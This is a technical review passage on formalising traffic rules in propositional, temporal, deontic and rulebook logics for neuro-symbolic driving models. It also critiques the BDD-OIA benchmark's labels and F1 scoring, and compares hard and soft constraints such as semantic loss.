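For a scene with a known number of road users, an engineer can turn such a formula back into propositional logic by writing a copy for each of them. With 20 road users, a relation between two of them, such as "is to the left of", needs 380 variables. Saz and colleagues calculate that p properties and r relations allow 2^(2p + 2r) complete descriptions of a pair of objects, so even ten properties and five relations give about a billion.

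The perception system also has to detect each road user and track it from frame to frame. Saz and colleagues avoided that problem by giving their vehicles written scene descriptions in a simulator. Using 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook, the vehicles completed ten scenarios without a collision when they shared the facts most relevant to the rules. When they shared facts without regard to relevance, under the same limits on communication, there were 16 collisions. Both conditions used the same rules, so the experiment shows how much the outcome depends on which facts the vehicles share.

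Some gaps are in the law itself. If four cars reach a junction together, each has another on its right, so the first-order rule correctly implies that all of them must wait.

The rule to "give way" is also hard to encode. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws, defines giving way as not proceeding if that might force others to brake or swerve abruptly. Applying this definition requires predicting what would happen if the car went, which an image of the present scene does not show.

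Maierhofer and colleagues replace this condition with numerical limits. The car must not make another vehicle within 15 metres brake at 1 m/s² or more, and it must leave intervals of one second and half a second around the moments when their paths cross. Braking at 1 m/s² is gentle, so their version is stricter than the treaty on this point, though that may be a sensible margin for a robot.

### An officer who overrules the light

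Under Article 6 of the United Nations convention, a police officer's instructions override signs, lights, road markings and the ordinary rules of the road. Article 5 adds that traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority. Written as separate rules, red ⇒ stop and officer_go ⇒ ¬stop contradict each other whenever an officer waves a car through a red light. The printed BDD-OIA rules contain similar contradictions.

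Propositional logic can express the ranking if the author builds it into one rule:

stop ⇔ officer_stop ∨ (¬officer_go ∧ (red ∨ (¬light ∧ stop_sign)))

where *light* means that a working traffic light controls the junction. The officer comes first, then the light, and the sign matters only if there is neither. Nothing in the ranking is lost. What suffers is maintenance, because each new exception has to go into the right place inside a formula that is already hard to read.

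The rule that drivers must stop when an officer signals has many exceptions. The convention recommends that an officer's raised arm not apply to drivers who can no longer stop safely or are already on the junction. It also recommends that outstretched arms stop only traffic that would cross the direction of the arms, so the same gesture can apply to some drivers and not others. Evaluating the concept *officer_stop* therefore requires knowing the car's position, direction and speed as well as recognising the officer. Maierhofer and colleagues left police signals out of their intersection rules.

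Esterle and colleagues handle exceptions to a rule by adding their negations to its condition. For the ban on passing on the right, they collected exceptions for special lanes, dense traffic and built-up areas, so the ban applies only when the car is in none of these situations. This works well for a fixed list, but whoever writes the rule has to find every exception before the rule is correct.

Defeasible logic keeps the rules separate and ranks them. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory or permitted, and the two combine naturally:

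- r₁: red ⇝ obligatory(stop)
- r₂: officer_go ⇝ ¬obligatory(stop)
- r₂ > r₁

The arrow ⇝ means "normally implies". An exception for emergency vehicles can be added later as a third ranked rule, without changing the other two. The deontic operator also makes it possible to say, without contradiction, that the car is obliged to stop and does not, which is a violation.

The law doesn't always rank conflicting rules. Esterle and colleagues found that the German regulations require drivers to merge alternately where a lane ends, but also give traffic on the main carriageway the right of way. The regulations don't establish which rule prevails. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal versions of the rules to find such conflicts automatically, but a legislator or a court still has to resolve them.

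Even an explicit ranking needs interpretation. Read literally, Article 6 ranks an officer's instructions above every traffic regulation, including the duty in Article 7 not to endanger people. A formula that followed this wording would let a car obey an officer's wave even when doing so endangered a pedestrian on the road.

### When every option breaks a rule

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane beside a solid white line. A self-driving car behind it must either wait, possibly for hours, or cross the line to get around it. According to the rules collected in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026), German case law allows drivers to cross "only in exceptional cases". A formula that forbids both crossing the line and blocking the road cannot be satisfied here, and it doesn't show which option is less bad.

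Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, are meant for such conflicts. A rulebook gives each rule a number that measures how badly a plan violates it, and it ranks the rules by importance. In the simplest case, with a complete ranking, plan A is better than plan B if

v_i(A) < v_i(B)

where v_i is the violation of the highest-ranked rule i on which the two plans differ.

Suppose a car can either wait or cross a solid line, and neither plan risks a collision. If the rules rank avoiding collisions first, not crossing solid lines second and keeping moving third, the car waits, whether the delay is one minute or ten hours, because waiting violates only the lowest rule. If the last two rules are swapped, the car makes the opposite mistake and crosses the line to save a second. An engineer can add a rule against blocking the road for more than two minutes and rank it above the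 solid-line rule. This gives sensible behaviour, but the two-minute limit is the engineer's own interpretation of "exceptional".

### Due care

A document from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) restates Article 13 of the convention as requiring drivers to control their vehicles so that they can "exercise due and proper care". Article 7 requires road users to "avoid any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic".

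An engineer can write ¬due_care ⇒ ¬forward, but the formula is useless until someone defines *due_care*. If annotators label images as careful or careless, the network learns their opinions. The richer languages can describe times, quantities, objects and priorities, but none of them specifies what counts as due care.

Courts sometimes set a number for a vague term in a traffic rule. German law requires an overtaking driver to go at a "substantially higher speed" than the other vehicle, and a court set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because they found no other value.

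Maierhofer and colleagues argue that courts need flexible rules because they often have to judge with little evidence, whereas autonomous vehicles record what happens around them and can apply exact limits. This is convincing for distances and speeds, but less so for due care, which also covers dangers that nobody has thought to put in a rule. Gilpin and Ilievski, in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, list brittle rules and constraints among the limits of neuro-symbolic systems, and mention that a car may react unpredictably to an unfamiliar signal, such as a flashing yellow light.

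A propositional formula can still exclude clear breaches of the standard. Driving at a person on the road is never careful, so any definition of due care can safely include person ⇒ ¬forward. More rules of this kind can catch more breaches, but satisfying them all, however many there are, doesn't prove that the driver took due care.

### Testing the formulas on recorded traffic

Researchers have tested temporal formulas on recordings of real drivers, which shows both how people drive and whether the formulas make sense. Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated motorway formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a set of drone recordings made in Germany. Each recording lasts several seconds.

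| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Do not brake without reason | 94.93% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| All rules together | 36.56% |

Three other rules, which cover stopping, U-turns and reversing, and forming an emergency lane, scored 100%. The recordings contained none of those situations, so these scores show only that the rules raised no false alarms.

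More than a third of the vehicles failed the distance test, even though the test is lenient because its assumed reaction time of 0.3 seconds is far shorter than a human driver's. Fewer than 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the failure rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. One possible reason is that a driver stuck close behind a slower car has no room to speed.

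About 90% of vehicles at intersections complied with the stop rule. Maierhofer and colleagues consider this low, because most vehicles in the recordings never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. Of those that did, many rolled slowly through, and others stopped on or just past the stop line.

Esterle and colleagues used recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China, in which about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind. Drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time in the German recordings and 4% in the Chinese ones. The much higher motorway rate is compatible with these figures because it counts every vehicle that came too close at any point, and because the two studies assume different reaction times.

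A high violation rate can mean that drivers ignore a rule or that its formula is wrong. Esterle and colleagues treat rates close to 100% as a probable sign of a faulty formula, and the recordings helped them find errors in their definitions. For rates like 10% or 37%, someone has to look at individual cases to tell which explanation applies.

Recorded driving includes many cars that follow too closely and roll through stop signs, so the data for a network trained on it will often conflict with a formula that states the law correctly. The tests also ran the formulas on positions measured from drone video, so they don't show how well the formulas would work with the concepts that a car's own camera can supply.

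### What the richer languages cost

Each of these languages needs more from the data, the computer or the training process than propositional logic does.

| Language | Data | Computation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or metric temporal logic | Video with concepts for every frame | A monitor that updates at each step | One label for a clip fits many different histories |
| Signal temporal logic | Measured speeds and distances | Arithmetic at each step | Graded errors, though the score often depends on a single moment |
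| First-order logic | Every road user, tracked, with relations between them | Copies of each rule for every object or pair | A label for the scene doesn't identify the object responsible |
| Defeasible and deontic logic | A ranking of conflicting rules | Finding which rules apply and which of them win | Exceptions are rare in recorded driving |
| Rulebooks | A measure of violation for every rule | Scoring and comparing all candidate plans | Low-ranked rules count only when higher ones tie |

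A *stop* label for a single image is already consistent with most descriptions of the scene, and adding time makes the label even less informative for learning. Suppose a network has to learn *stopped* from ten-frame clips, and the only label is that the car stopped at some point. Of the 1,024 possible true-or-false sequences, 1,023 fit that label.

Engineers can also convert a temporal rule into propositional logic by giving each frame its own variables. At ten frames per second, a three-second stop covers 30 frames, so BDD-OIA's 21 concepts become 630 variables. A 30-frame window is still too short for a car that stops, waits a minute for a gap and then goes, because the window no longer includes the stop when the car moves.

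Monitoring a finished formula takes much less computation than learning from it. Esterle and colleagues used existing software to compile each temporal rule into an automaton, a machine that changes state as new observations arrive. The automaton doesn't have to store the whole drive, because its current state records what matters about the past.

### Language models and the traffic code

The effort of writing and maintaining rules by hand is a major obstacle to all these approaches. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, describe rule bases in temporal logic as laborious to build, costly to update when the law changes and hard to extend to complex situations. Their team and Zin's both used language models for this work, but with different goals.

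Zin and colleagues translated 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules about objects. The rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line. One allows drivers to cross the line when it marks the edge of the carriageway, and another forbids them from crossing it to identify an offender. A third lets properly stored cargo stick out over the line under certain conditions. BDD-OIA has one solid-line concept for each side of the car.

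The model was GPT-4.1, which is well behind current ones. It translated 12 rules correctly from ordinary English with the help of examples, and 11 from a more regular form of English. With a prompt that made it identify the parts of the rule and describe the scene before writing code, it got 15 right. One of the five rules it got wrong forbids a driver to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. The model failed to make the narrow lane the reason for the ban. Zin and colleagues also describe more general weaknesses, which match the difficulties above:

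- For rules like "Stop until the light turns green", the model tended to write a fixed prohibition with no reference to time.
- It wrote safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without defining a safe distance.
- It captured many exceptions that begin with "unless", but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules wins.

A better model could probably fix the first of these if it wrote in a temporal language. It could also propose a plausible number for the safe distance, but that number would not necessarily have a basis in law.

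Jian and colleagues start by identifying which provisions apply to a driving situation. They divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and sorted driving situations into 227 categories, such as types of junction. When they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which categories a provision applied to, it found 96% of the correct ones, but only 19% of the categories it named were correct. It tended to add categories that often occur together on the road, such as intersections whenever a provision mentioned traffic lights. After additional training for each category, 76% of the categories it named were correct, and it still found 95% of the correct ones.

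Their system then writes out what the car must and must not do, and they report gains of 37% to 38% in the accuracy of these requirements. The measures they describe compare wording and meaning with a reference text. Such scores are a weak test for legal rules, because "must overtake" would score 0.8 on single-word overlap with "must not overtake", sharing two of its three words. They score obligations and prohibitions separately, which should catch some of these reversals. A program can test a logical formula more strictly by checking whether the formula accepts exactly the right cases.

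### The case for a small propositional core

Despite these limits, the best argument for using propositional logic for traffic rules is that people can check it completely. A computer can do this almost instantly for the BDD-OIA formula, which has 25 variables. Over ten frames, those variables have 2²⁵⁰ possible assignments, so checking a temporal version requires specialised tools and more trust in them. A small formula is also easier to build into a network's output exactly, which makes it possible to guarantee zero violations.

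The richer systems are also closer to propositional logic than they look. Maierhofer and colleagues compute conditions such as *in_same_lane* and *keeps_safe_distance* first and pass only true or false to the temporal formula, so the braking equation is outside the logic there too. They list hiding time inside such conditions as a workaround that propositional logic needs, but their own formulas do the same for distance, braking and priority.

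An engineer can move some judgements out of the formula more safely than others. *Has_stopped* is a good candidate because the car can calculate it from wheel speed and its position on a map, without a neural network, and the definition fits in a few lines that a lawyer can read. *Safe_gap* is nearly as good if the car measures distances reliably, although someone has to choose the braking values and adjust them for rain. *Officer_stop* is harder because the car has to recognise a person, a gesture and whom the gesture is meant for.

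After an accident, an investigator can check *has_stopped* against the logged wheel speed, but no measurement exists for *due_care*, so it can only be compared with other people's opinions. If a developer adds *due_care* to the formula, the rule looks complete, but whoever labelled the training data has decided the hardest legal question, which is what counts as due care.

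## The BDD-OIA benchmark and what its scores measure

The labels in BDD-OIA are the judgements of crowd workers. Xu and colleagues selected crowded scenes in different weather and at different times of day from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and which of 21 explanations applied. The dataset contains 22,924 five-second clips: 16,082 for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing. Most projects, including the original one, give their networks only the last frame of each clip.

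The scenes are busier than ordinary traffic, with an average of 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles per image, compared with 1.2 and 9.7 in BDD100K. The exact selection rule is uncertain, because the paper requires at least five pedestrians or cyclists *and* more than five vehicles, while the project's web page has "or" between the two conditions.

The workers marked every action that was possible, not just the one the driver took. Xu and colleagues also tried labels derived from the car's motion sensors, which record only what the driver did. These labels included 111 left turns and 94 right turns among 11,236 training images. The network trained on them scored an F1 of 0.133 for left turns, against 0.522 for a network trained on the workers' labels. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different labels to predict.

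The original plan had six actions, with lane changes separate from turns. Turns were so rare that Xu and colleagues merged the two, so *turn left* includes moving into the left lane. *Forward* applies to 12,491 frames, *stop* to 10,432, *left* to about 5,900 and *right* to about 6,500. The full name of *stop* is "stop/slow down", which matters for the rule formula.

### Two lists of names for the same labels

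The published counts for the 21 explanations look wrong. According to the 2020 paper, a cyclist blocked the way in 5,255 frames, but a person did in only 163 and a car in 233. The counts also include 4,503 frames with no lane on the right but only 150 with no lane on the left.

*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) contains the same 21 numbers in the same order, with different names beside them.

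| Position | Frames | Name in the 2020 paper | Name in the 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,805 | green light | follow traffic |
| 2 | 3,489 | follow traffic | clear road |
| 3 | 4,838 | clear road | green light |
| 4 | 5,381 | traffic light | obstacle: car |
| 5 | 1,539 | traffic sign | obstacle: person |
| 6 | 233 | obstacle: car | obstacle: rider |
| 7 | 163 | obstacle: person | obstacle: other |
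| 8 | 5,255 | obstacle: rider | traffic light |
| 9 | 455 | obstacle: other | traffic sign |
| 10 | 150 | no lane on the left | front car turning left |
| 11 | 666 | obstacles on the left | on the left-turn lane |
| 12 | 316 | solid line on the left | light allows left turn |
| 13 | 154 | on the left-turn lane | front car turning right |
| 14 | 885 | light allows left turn | on the right-turn lane |
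| 15 | 365 | front car turning left | light allows right turn |
| 16 | 4,503 | no lane on the right | obstacles on the left |
| 17 | 4,514 | obstacles on the right | no lane on the left |
| 18 | 3,660 | solid line on the right | solid line on the left |
| 19 | 6,081 | on the right-turn lane | obstacles on the right |
| 20 | 4,022 | light allows right turn | no lane on the right |
| 21 | 2,161 | front car turning right | solid line on the right |

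The 2026 names are almost certainly correct. Under them, cars are the most common obstacle, riders are rare, and the numbers of missing lanes on the left (4,514) and the right (4,022) are similar. A third set of counts also supports them. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (Ling, Wan and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,397 frames with obstacles on the left in a cleaned subset about half the size of the full dataset. Under the 2020 names, the full dataset has only 666 such frames. Three more of the paper's counts are also too large for the 2020 names, and none is too large for the 2026 names.

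Voxel51's *BDDOIA Safe/Unsafe Action Dataset for FiftyOne*, the documentation of a community plugin for browsing the data, still assigns the older names to numbered label positions. Its count for each position is within 14 frames of the table's, so anyone who loads the labels this way and searches for riders will mostly get frames with traffic lights.

The harm from using the wrong names depends on the rule. Both lists put the three reasons to go in positions 1 to 3 and the six reasons to stop in positions 4 to 9. The repaired rules for *stop* and *forward* join each group with "or", so they give the same answer under either list. A developer could have the names wrong and see no effect on those two actions. The wrong names do affect the turning rules. Under the 2020 names, a car in the left-turn lane (position 11) appears to have an obstacle on its left, and a car in the right-turn lane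 (position 14) appears to have a green light for turning left.

Concept scores are also unreliable, because a score reported for "rider" may be the score for traffic lights. The published counts can't show which list a codebase follows. The simplest check is to open a few dozen frames with a label in position 8 and see whether they contain cyclists or traffic lights.

The caption in the 2020 paper probably swaps the counts for left lane changes and left turns. It attributes 838 of the left labels to lane changes and 5,064 to turns, although the paper's text describes turns as rare. With the 2026 names, 666 frames show a car in the left-turn lane, which fits 838 turns much better than 5,064.

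Even with the correct names, the two-way turning rule contradicts many action labels. It permits a left turn only if one of three reasons for it is true. Those three reasons have at most 1,404 labels under either list, while about 5,900 frames have the label *left*, so the rule must contradict the action label in at least roughly 4,500 frames. This happens because the benchmark merges turns with lane changes. The explanations include reasons to turn, such as being in a turning lane, but for lane changes they only cover why a car *can't* make one, so the workers had nothing to mark when a lane change was possible.

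### Reasons are not the same as concepts

Xu and colleagues collected the 21 labels as explanations of actions, and later researchers reused them as concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022), Sawada and Nakamura trained a network that predicts the explanations and then derives the action from them. Marconato and colleagues based their rules on the same labels a year later. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) still describes the task as classifying "the reasons (concepts) behind each action".

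Concepts and explanations differ in what a missing label means. If *person* is a concept, a missing label means that nobody is on the road, but if it is an explanation, the worker may only have given a different reason. For example, a worker may explain *stop* by the red light alone, even though people are crossing in front of the car.

The label counts suggest that workers often gave only one reason for stopping when several applied. The six reasons to stop have 13,026 labels in total, and 10,432 frames have the label *stop*. If each of those frames has at least one reason, then at least three quarters have exactly one. That share seems high for streets this crowded, where red lights tend to come with queues and pedestrians. Likewise, the average image contains eight pedestrians, but less than 7% of frames have the label *person*. Many of those pedestrians were probably on the pavement,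 where leaving them out is correct, but the labels don't distinguish them from people in the road whom a worker didn't mention.

Suppose 100 test images contain a green light. In 60 of them the car can go, and the workers marked the light as the reason. In the other 40 something blocks the road, so they marked the obstacle instead. A perfect green-light detector finds all 100 lights, which gives it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. A network that reports a green light only when the car can go has an F1 of 1, although it has learned the wrong concept.

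Incomplete labels also make the six-concept stop rule look more accurate than it is. The rule agrees with nearly all the stop labels, but the workers chose their reasons to fit the actions. A rule that derives the actions from those reasons should therefore agree with most labels, even if it would fail on a complete description of the road.

An experiment by Hosseini Azad and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a network to predict only the explanations, and gave it either predicted actions or the correct ones. The correct actions raised the overall F1 for explanations from 0.542 to 0.607. Some gain would occur with any labels, since knowing that the car must stop narrows down what the scene could contain. The experiment can't separate that effect from the workers' habit of explaining only the actions they had marked.

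### Contradictory and mistaken labels

Some frames are labeled both *forward* and *stop*. We can estimate how many from the image counts in Voxel51's plugin, which keeps only one action per image. It has 12,491 images under *forward*, the same as the published total, but 9,810 under *stop*, 622 fewer than published. If the plugin keeps *forward* whenever a frame has both labels, about 622 frames (2.7%) have both.

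A frame labelled both *forward* and *stop* is not necessarily mislabelled. Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, interpret such a frame as one in which the driver can go forward or slow down, and both are often reasonable near a crossing. In the rule stop ⇒ ¬forward, however, *stop* means that the car must stand still. A predictor with that rule as a hard constraint will always get at least one of the two labels wrong in these frames, however accurate its perception is.

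Other labels are wrong. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, show an image with the explanation "traffic light is green" and no traffic light in view. The workers labelled clips, so the car may have passed the light before the last frame. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show a snowy street where the labels permit a right turn, although snow, a pavement and a pedestrian leave no lane there. Their network predicted that the car could not turn right, which was scored as an error. They argue that its scores would have been significantly higher if such cases counted as correct, but two example images are not enough to establish that. Xu and colleagues don't report how many workers labelled each clip or how often they agreed, so it is unknown how well a second person would score against the labels.

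Ling and colleagues tried to clean the data by removing duplicate images and images with missing or empty annotations. This removed more than 11,600 images, about half the dataset, and left 7,946 for training, 1,118 for validation and 2,236 for testing. They don't report how many images they removed for each reason. Only 71 images in Voxel51's counts lack an ordinary action label, so most of the removed images were presumably duplicates or had no explanations.

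It is unclear whether copies of the same image were in both the training and test sets before this cleaning, which would have made earlier test scores too high. It is also unclear why the mix of labels changed so much. By the 2026 names, the cleaned set keeps 69% of the traffic lights given as a reason to stop, but only 23% of the green lights. Perhaps the duplicates were mostly scenes with green lights, or perhaps some of the names are still mismatched. The cleaned version is available only on request, and other projects have continued to use the full set or something close to it.

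### Two ways of averaging F1

For a single label, F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For a given label, TP is the number of images where the model predicts it correctly, FP the number where the model predicts it wrongly, and FN the number where the model misses it. BDD-OIA has four action labels and 21 explanation labels, so researchers need an average, and they usually report two averages. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes one as a mean over labels and the other as an overall score over all predictions.

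Suppose a model never permits left turns and is otherwise perfect on these four images:

| Image | Correct actions | Predicted actions | F1 for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forward | forward | 1 |
| 2 | forward, left | forward | 0.67 |
| 3 | stop | stop | 1 |
| 4 | stop | stop | 1 |

The *overall F1* is the average of the last column, 0.92. The *mean F1* is the average of the separate scores for each action. These are 1 for *forward*, 1 for *stop* and 0 for *left*, so the mean F1 is 0.67. Some programs instead calculate an overall score by adding up the counts for all labels, which gives 0.89 here. It isn't entirely clear from Xu and colleagues' formula which version of the overall F1 they used.

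Neuro-symbolic papers mostly report the mean F1 across labels, also called macro F1. A model that ignores rare labels scores poorly on this measure, but a few images can also change the score a lot. In Hosseini Azad and colleagues' results, three of the 21 explanations have an F1 of zero, and each occurs in only 23 to 34 test images, by Voxel51's counts. Excluding them would raise the mean from 0.384 to 0.448. On nu-AR, a smaller dataset with the same kinds of label, two explanations never occur but still count as zero, so even a perfect model could score no more than 0.905.

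By the published counts, a program that marked all four actions as possible in every image would have a mean F1 of about 0.55, and one that marked all 21 explanations every time would have about 0.20. Xu and colleagues' best model did much better than these baselines on actions (0.718) but hardly better on explanations (0.208).

### Scores from 2020 to 2026

| Model | Actions, mean | Actions, overall | Explanations, mean | Explanations, overall |
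|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 baseline, 2020 | 0.392 | 0.601 | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.422 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2021 | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.644 | 0.525 |
| Sawada and Nakamura, 2022 | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.342 | 0.522 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025, last frame | 0.738 | 0.750 | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025, 15 frames | 0.748 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues, 2026 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.563 |

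Action scores have barely improved, while explanation scores have risen much more. With the last frame as input, the best overall action score rose from 0.734 to 0.750 in five years, and using 15 frames of video raised it to 0.762. The 2026 model scores lower on actions than the 2020 model. The overall explanation score rose from 0.422 to 0.563. Mistaken and contradictory labels may be limiting the action scores, but this is only a guess without a measure of agreement between annotators.

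The mean scores of Dong and colleagues aren't comparable with the others. In the other papers, rare explanations bring the mean explanation score far below the overall score, but in theirs the mean is higher. They probably calculated it differently, so their action mean of 0.750, nominally the highest in the table, is also doubtful.

Smaller differences affect the other rows. Hosseini Azad and colleagues used 22,835 images, 89 fewer than the original, and took most of the older scores from earlier papers. Sawada and Nakamura give 16,802 training images, which doesn't fit their total and is probably 16,082 with two digits swapped. Results on Ling and colleagues' cleaned data come from a test set half the size and can't be compared with any of these. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of action labels that a model gets right, on which a model that permitted no actions would score about 61%,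 although its F1 would be zero.

Hu and colleagues also tested five open vision-language models on BDD-OIA without training them on it. The best, InternVL2-40B, had a mean action F1 of 0.558, barely more than the 0.55 from permitting every action. For *forward*, all five scored between 0.700 and 0.713, and a program that always answers "yes" would get 0.704. These models are well behind current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what such models can do now.

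Xu and colleagues reported early on that training a network to explain actions also made it better at choosing them, raising overall action F1 from 0.675 to 0.734. That finding looks weaker today because adding explanations to Hosseini Azad and colleagues' network changed action scores by about 0.01 at most.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues also introduced a Joint F1 score, which counts a prediction as correct only when the action and a matching reason are both correct. Their model scored 0.487 overall. They interpret this as the correct decision for the correct reason in 48.73% of cases, but an F1 score isn't a share of cases. Their list of 33 valid action-reason pairs includes "solid line on the left" as a reason for moving forward. A high score would therefore show that a model pairs actions and reasons as the annotations do, but not that the reason led to the action.

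### SDD-OIA, the synthetic replacement

Bortolotti and colleagues created SDD-OIA for their rsbench suite because BDD-OIA isn't suited to testing how models behave on unfamiliar data. It has the same actions, concepts and default rules, but its images are computer-generated street scenes, rendered with the 3D program Blender at 469 × 387 pixels. The generator works backwards from the answer:

1. It draws an action label, such as *stop*.
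2. It picks a combination of concepts that leads to that label under the rules.
3. It renders a scene that shows those concepts.

The concept labels are therefore complete by construction, except perhaps where one object hides another. A pedestrian in the scene is labelled whether or not there is also a red light.

Researchers can also decide which combinations appear in training and which appear only in the test. For example, they could train a model on scenes where pedestrians appear only at red lights, then test it on scenes with pedestrians but no red light. With BDD-OIA, they would have to search for such frames, and the labels are unreliable in this case because a worker who marked the light may have left out the pedestrian.

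The best example is a test with an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. Bortolotti and colleagues keep the concepts and change the rules by adding a variable, *emergency*:

(¬emergency ⇒ original rule) ∧ (emergency ⇒ alternative rule)

The paper prints ¬emergency in both halves, evidently by mistake. For every SDD-OIA scene, a program can work out the correct action under the new rule from the known concepts. On BDD-OIA, the same calculation would wrongly let the ambulance drive whenever people were crossing at a red light and the worker had marked only the light, and the benchmark would count that as correct.

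The suite's program for counting possible reasoning shortcuts also works on SDD-OIA but not on BDD-OIA. All this control makes SDD-OIA less realistic. Its rendered streets lack the glare, dirt and clutter of dashcam footage, and its mix of scenes follows the generator's settings rather than real traffic. Failure on SDD-OIA is good evidence that a method can learn the wrong concepts, but success is weaker evidence about how the method would perform on real roads.

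### What neither the labels nor the scores cover

A single frame doesn't show whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb or back onto it, or how fast the camera car is going. Using video raised the overall F1 of Hu and colleagues' model by only 0.012. The small gain may reflect the labels more than the value of motion, since *stop* covers everything from easing off to an emergency stop. PSI, another dataset they used, labels each clip with whether the driver should speed up, slow down or hold speed, which is closer to a driving decision.

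Nobody drove the car according to the labels, so the benchmark doesn't show what would have happened if they had. The Voxel51 plugin adds an "unsafe" action to each image, but only by swapping *forward* with *stop* and *left* with *right*. Stopping therefore counts as unsafe wherever the label is *forward*, even if it would only have delayed the driver by a few seconds.

The workers marked what seemed possible to them, without a traffic code or a record of which state's law applied, so the labels contain no legal judgement. A high label F1 means that a model's predictions match those workers' labels. A developer who wants to claim legal compliance needs someone to judge the scenes against the law.

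F1 also does not reflect how serious an error is. If a model has the scores that Xu and colleagues reported and predicts each action about as often as the workers marked it, predicting *forward* in one image where the correct answer is *stop* lowers its mean F1 slightly less than missing one permitted right turn. The first mistake counts as two errors, a wrong *forward* and a missed *stop*, but right turns are rarer, so each one affects the mean more.

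## Making a neural network respect the formula

An engineer can apply a rule formula to a neural network as a hard or soft constraint. A hard constraint acts on the model's output and rules out every violation. A soft constraint only adds a penalty during training, so the finished model can still violate the formula. Hard constraints are appealing for traffic rules, but they usually require more computation, and some give surprising results when the network's predictions are uncertain.

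The crossing rule, K = (pedestrian ∨ red) ⇔ stop, is enough to compare the main methods. As before, the concept extractor returns 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian in the example image.

### Adding up the possible scenes

Three combinations of these two concepts lead to *stop*, and their probabilities add up to 0.92. DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to a probabilistic version of Prolog, calculates actions in this way. Marconato and colleagues give the general formula for the probability of an action y in an image x:

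p(y | x) = (1/Z) · Σ p(c | x), over all concept settings c that satisfy K together with y

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1. Training adjusts the concept extractor to raise the logarithm of p(y | x) for the labelled action.

In the crossing example, Z is 1 because K allows exactly one action for every setting. Z falls below 1 when K also contains facts about the concepts. Suppose the extractor returns 0.9 for a red light and 0.6 for a green one, and K includes red ⇒ ¬green. K then excludes the combination of both lights, which has probability 0.54. The remaining combinations add up to 0.46, which is Z. The layer divides by Z and returns 0.78 for red only, 0.13 for green only and 0.09 for neither. This result looks fairly confident, although the layer has discarded more than half of the network's probability. An engineer who logs Z can find the images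 for which the network assigns high probability to combinations that K rules out.

Semantic probabilistic layers, which Bortolotti and colleagues used in their experiments, apply the same idea to concepts and actions together. The network predicts a probability for every variable, including the action. The layer sets the probability of every assignment that violates K to zero and rescales the rest:

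p(c, y | x) = q(c, y | x) / Z if c and y satisfy K, and 0 otherwise

where q is the network's own prediction. If the network gives *stop* a probability of 0.6 directly, the valid assignments with *stop* have a total of 0.92 × 0.6 = 0.552, and the one with *go* has 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032. After rescaling, *stop* has a probability of 0.945.

The network's direct prediction of the action can also outweigh its concept predictions. If the network assigns *stop* a probability of only 0.05, rescaling raises it to 0.38, and the most probable assignment is no pedestrian, no red light and *go*. This output satisfies K only because the layer has discarded a red light to which the network assigned a probability of 0.9. The hard constraint makes the concepts and the action agree, but it does not determine which of them changes.

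### A penalty for breaking the rule

The semantic loss uses the same sum as a training penalty. For an image labelled *stop*, it is

−ln (0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02) = −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.083

For an image labelled *go*, the same concept probabilities would give a penalty of −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53, which is 30 times as large. Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus the semantic loss multiplied by a weight μ, which the engineer chooses.

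Bortolotti and colleagues use a version that needs no action label. It measures the probability that the network's predicted concepts and action together satisfy K. With a direct prediction of 0.6 for *stop*, the probability of satisfying K is 0.552 + 0.032 = 0.584, and the loss is 0.54.

A network trained with the semantic loss runs without the formula after training, which saves memory and time but removes any guarantee that its outputs satisfy the formula. According to Marconato and colleagues, training with this loss has the same effect on the concept extractor as training with a probabilistic layer, if training reaches the optimum. They add that even if the loss is zero on the training images, it may not be zero on new ones.

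### Fuzzy logic

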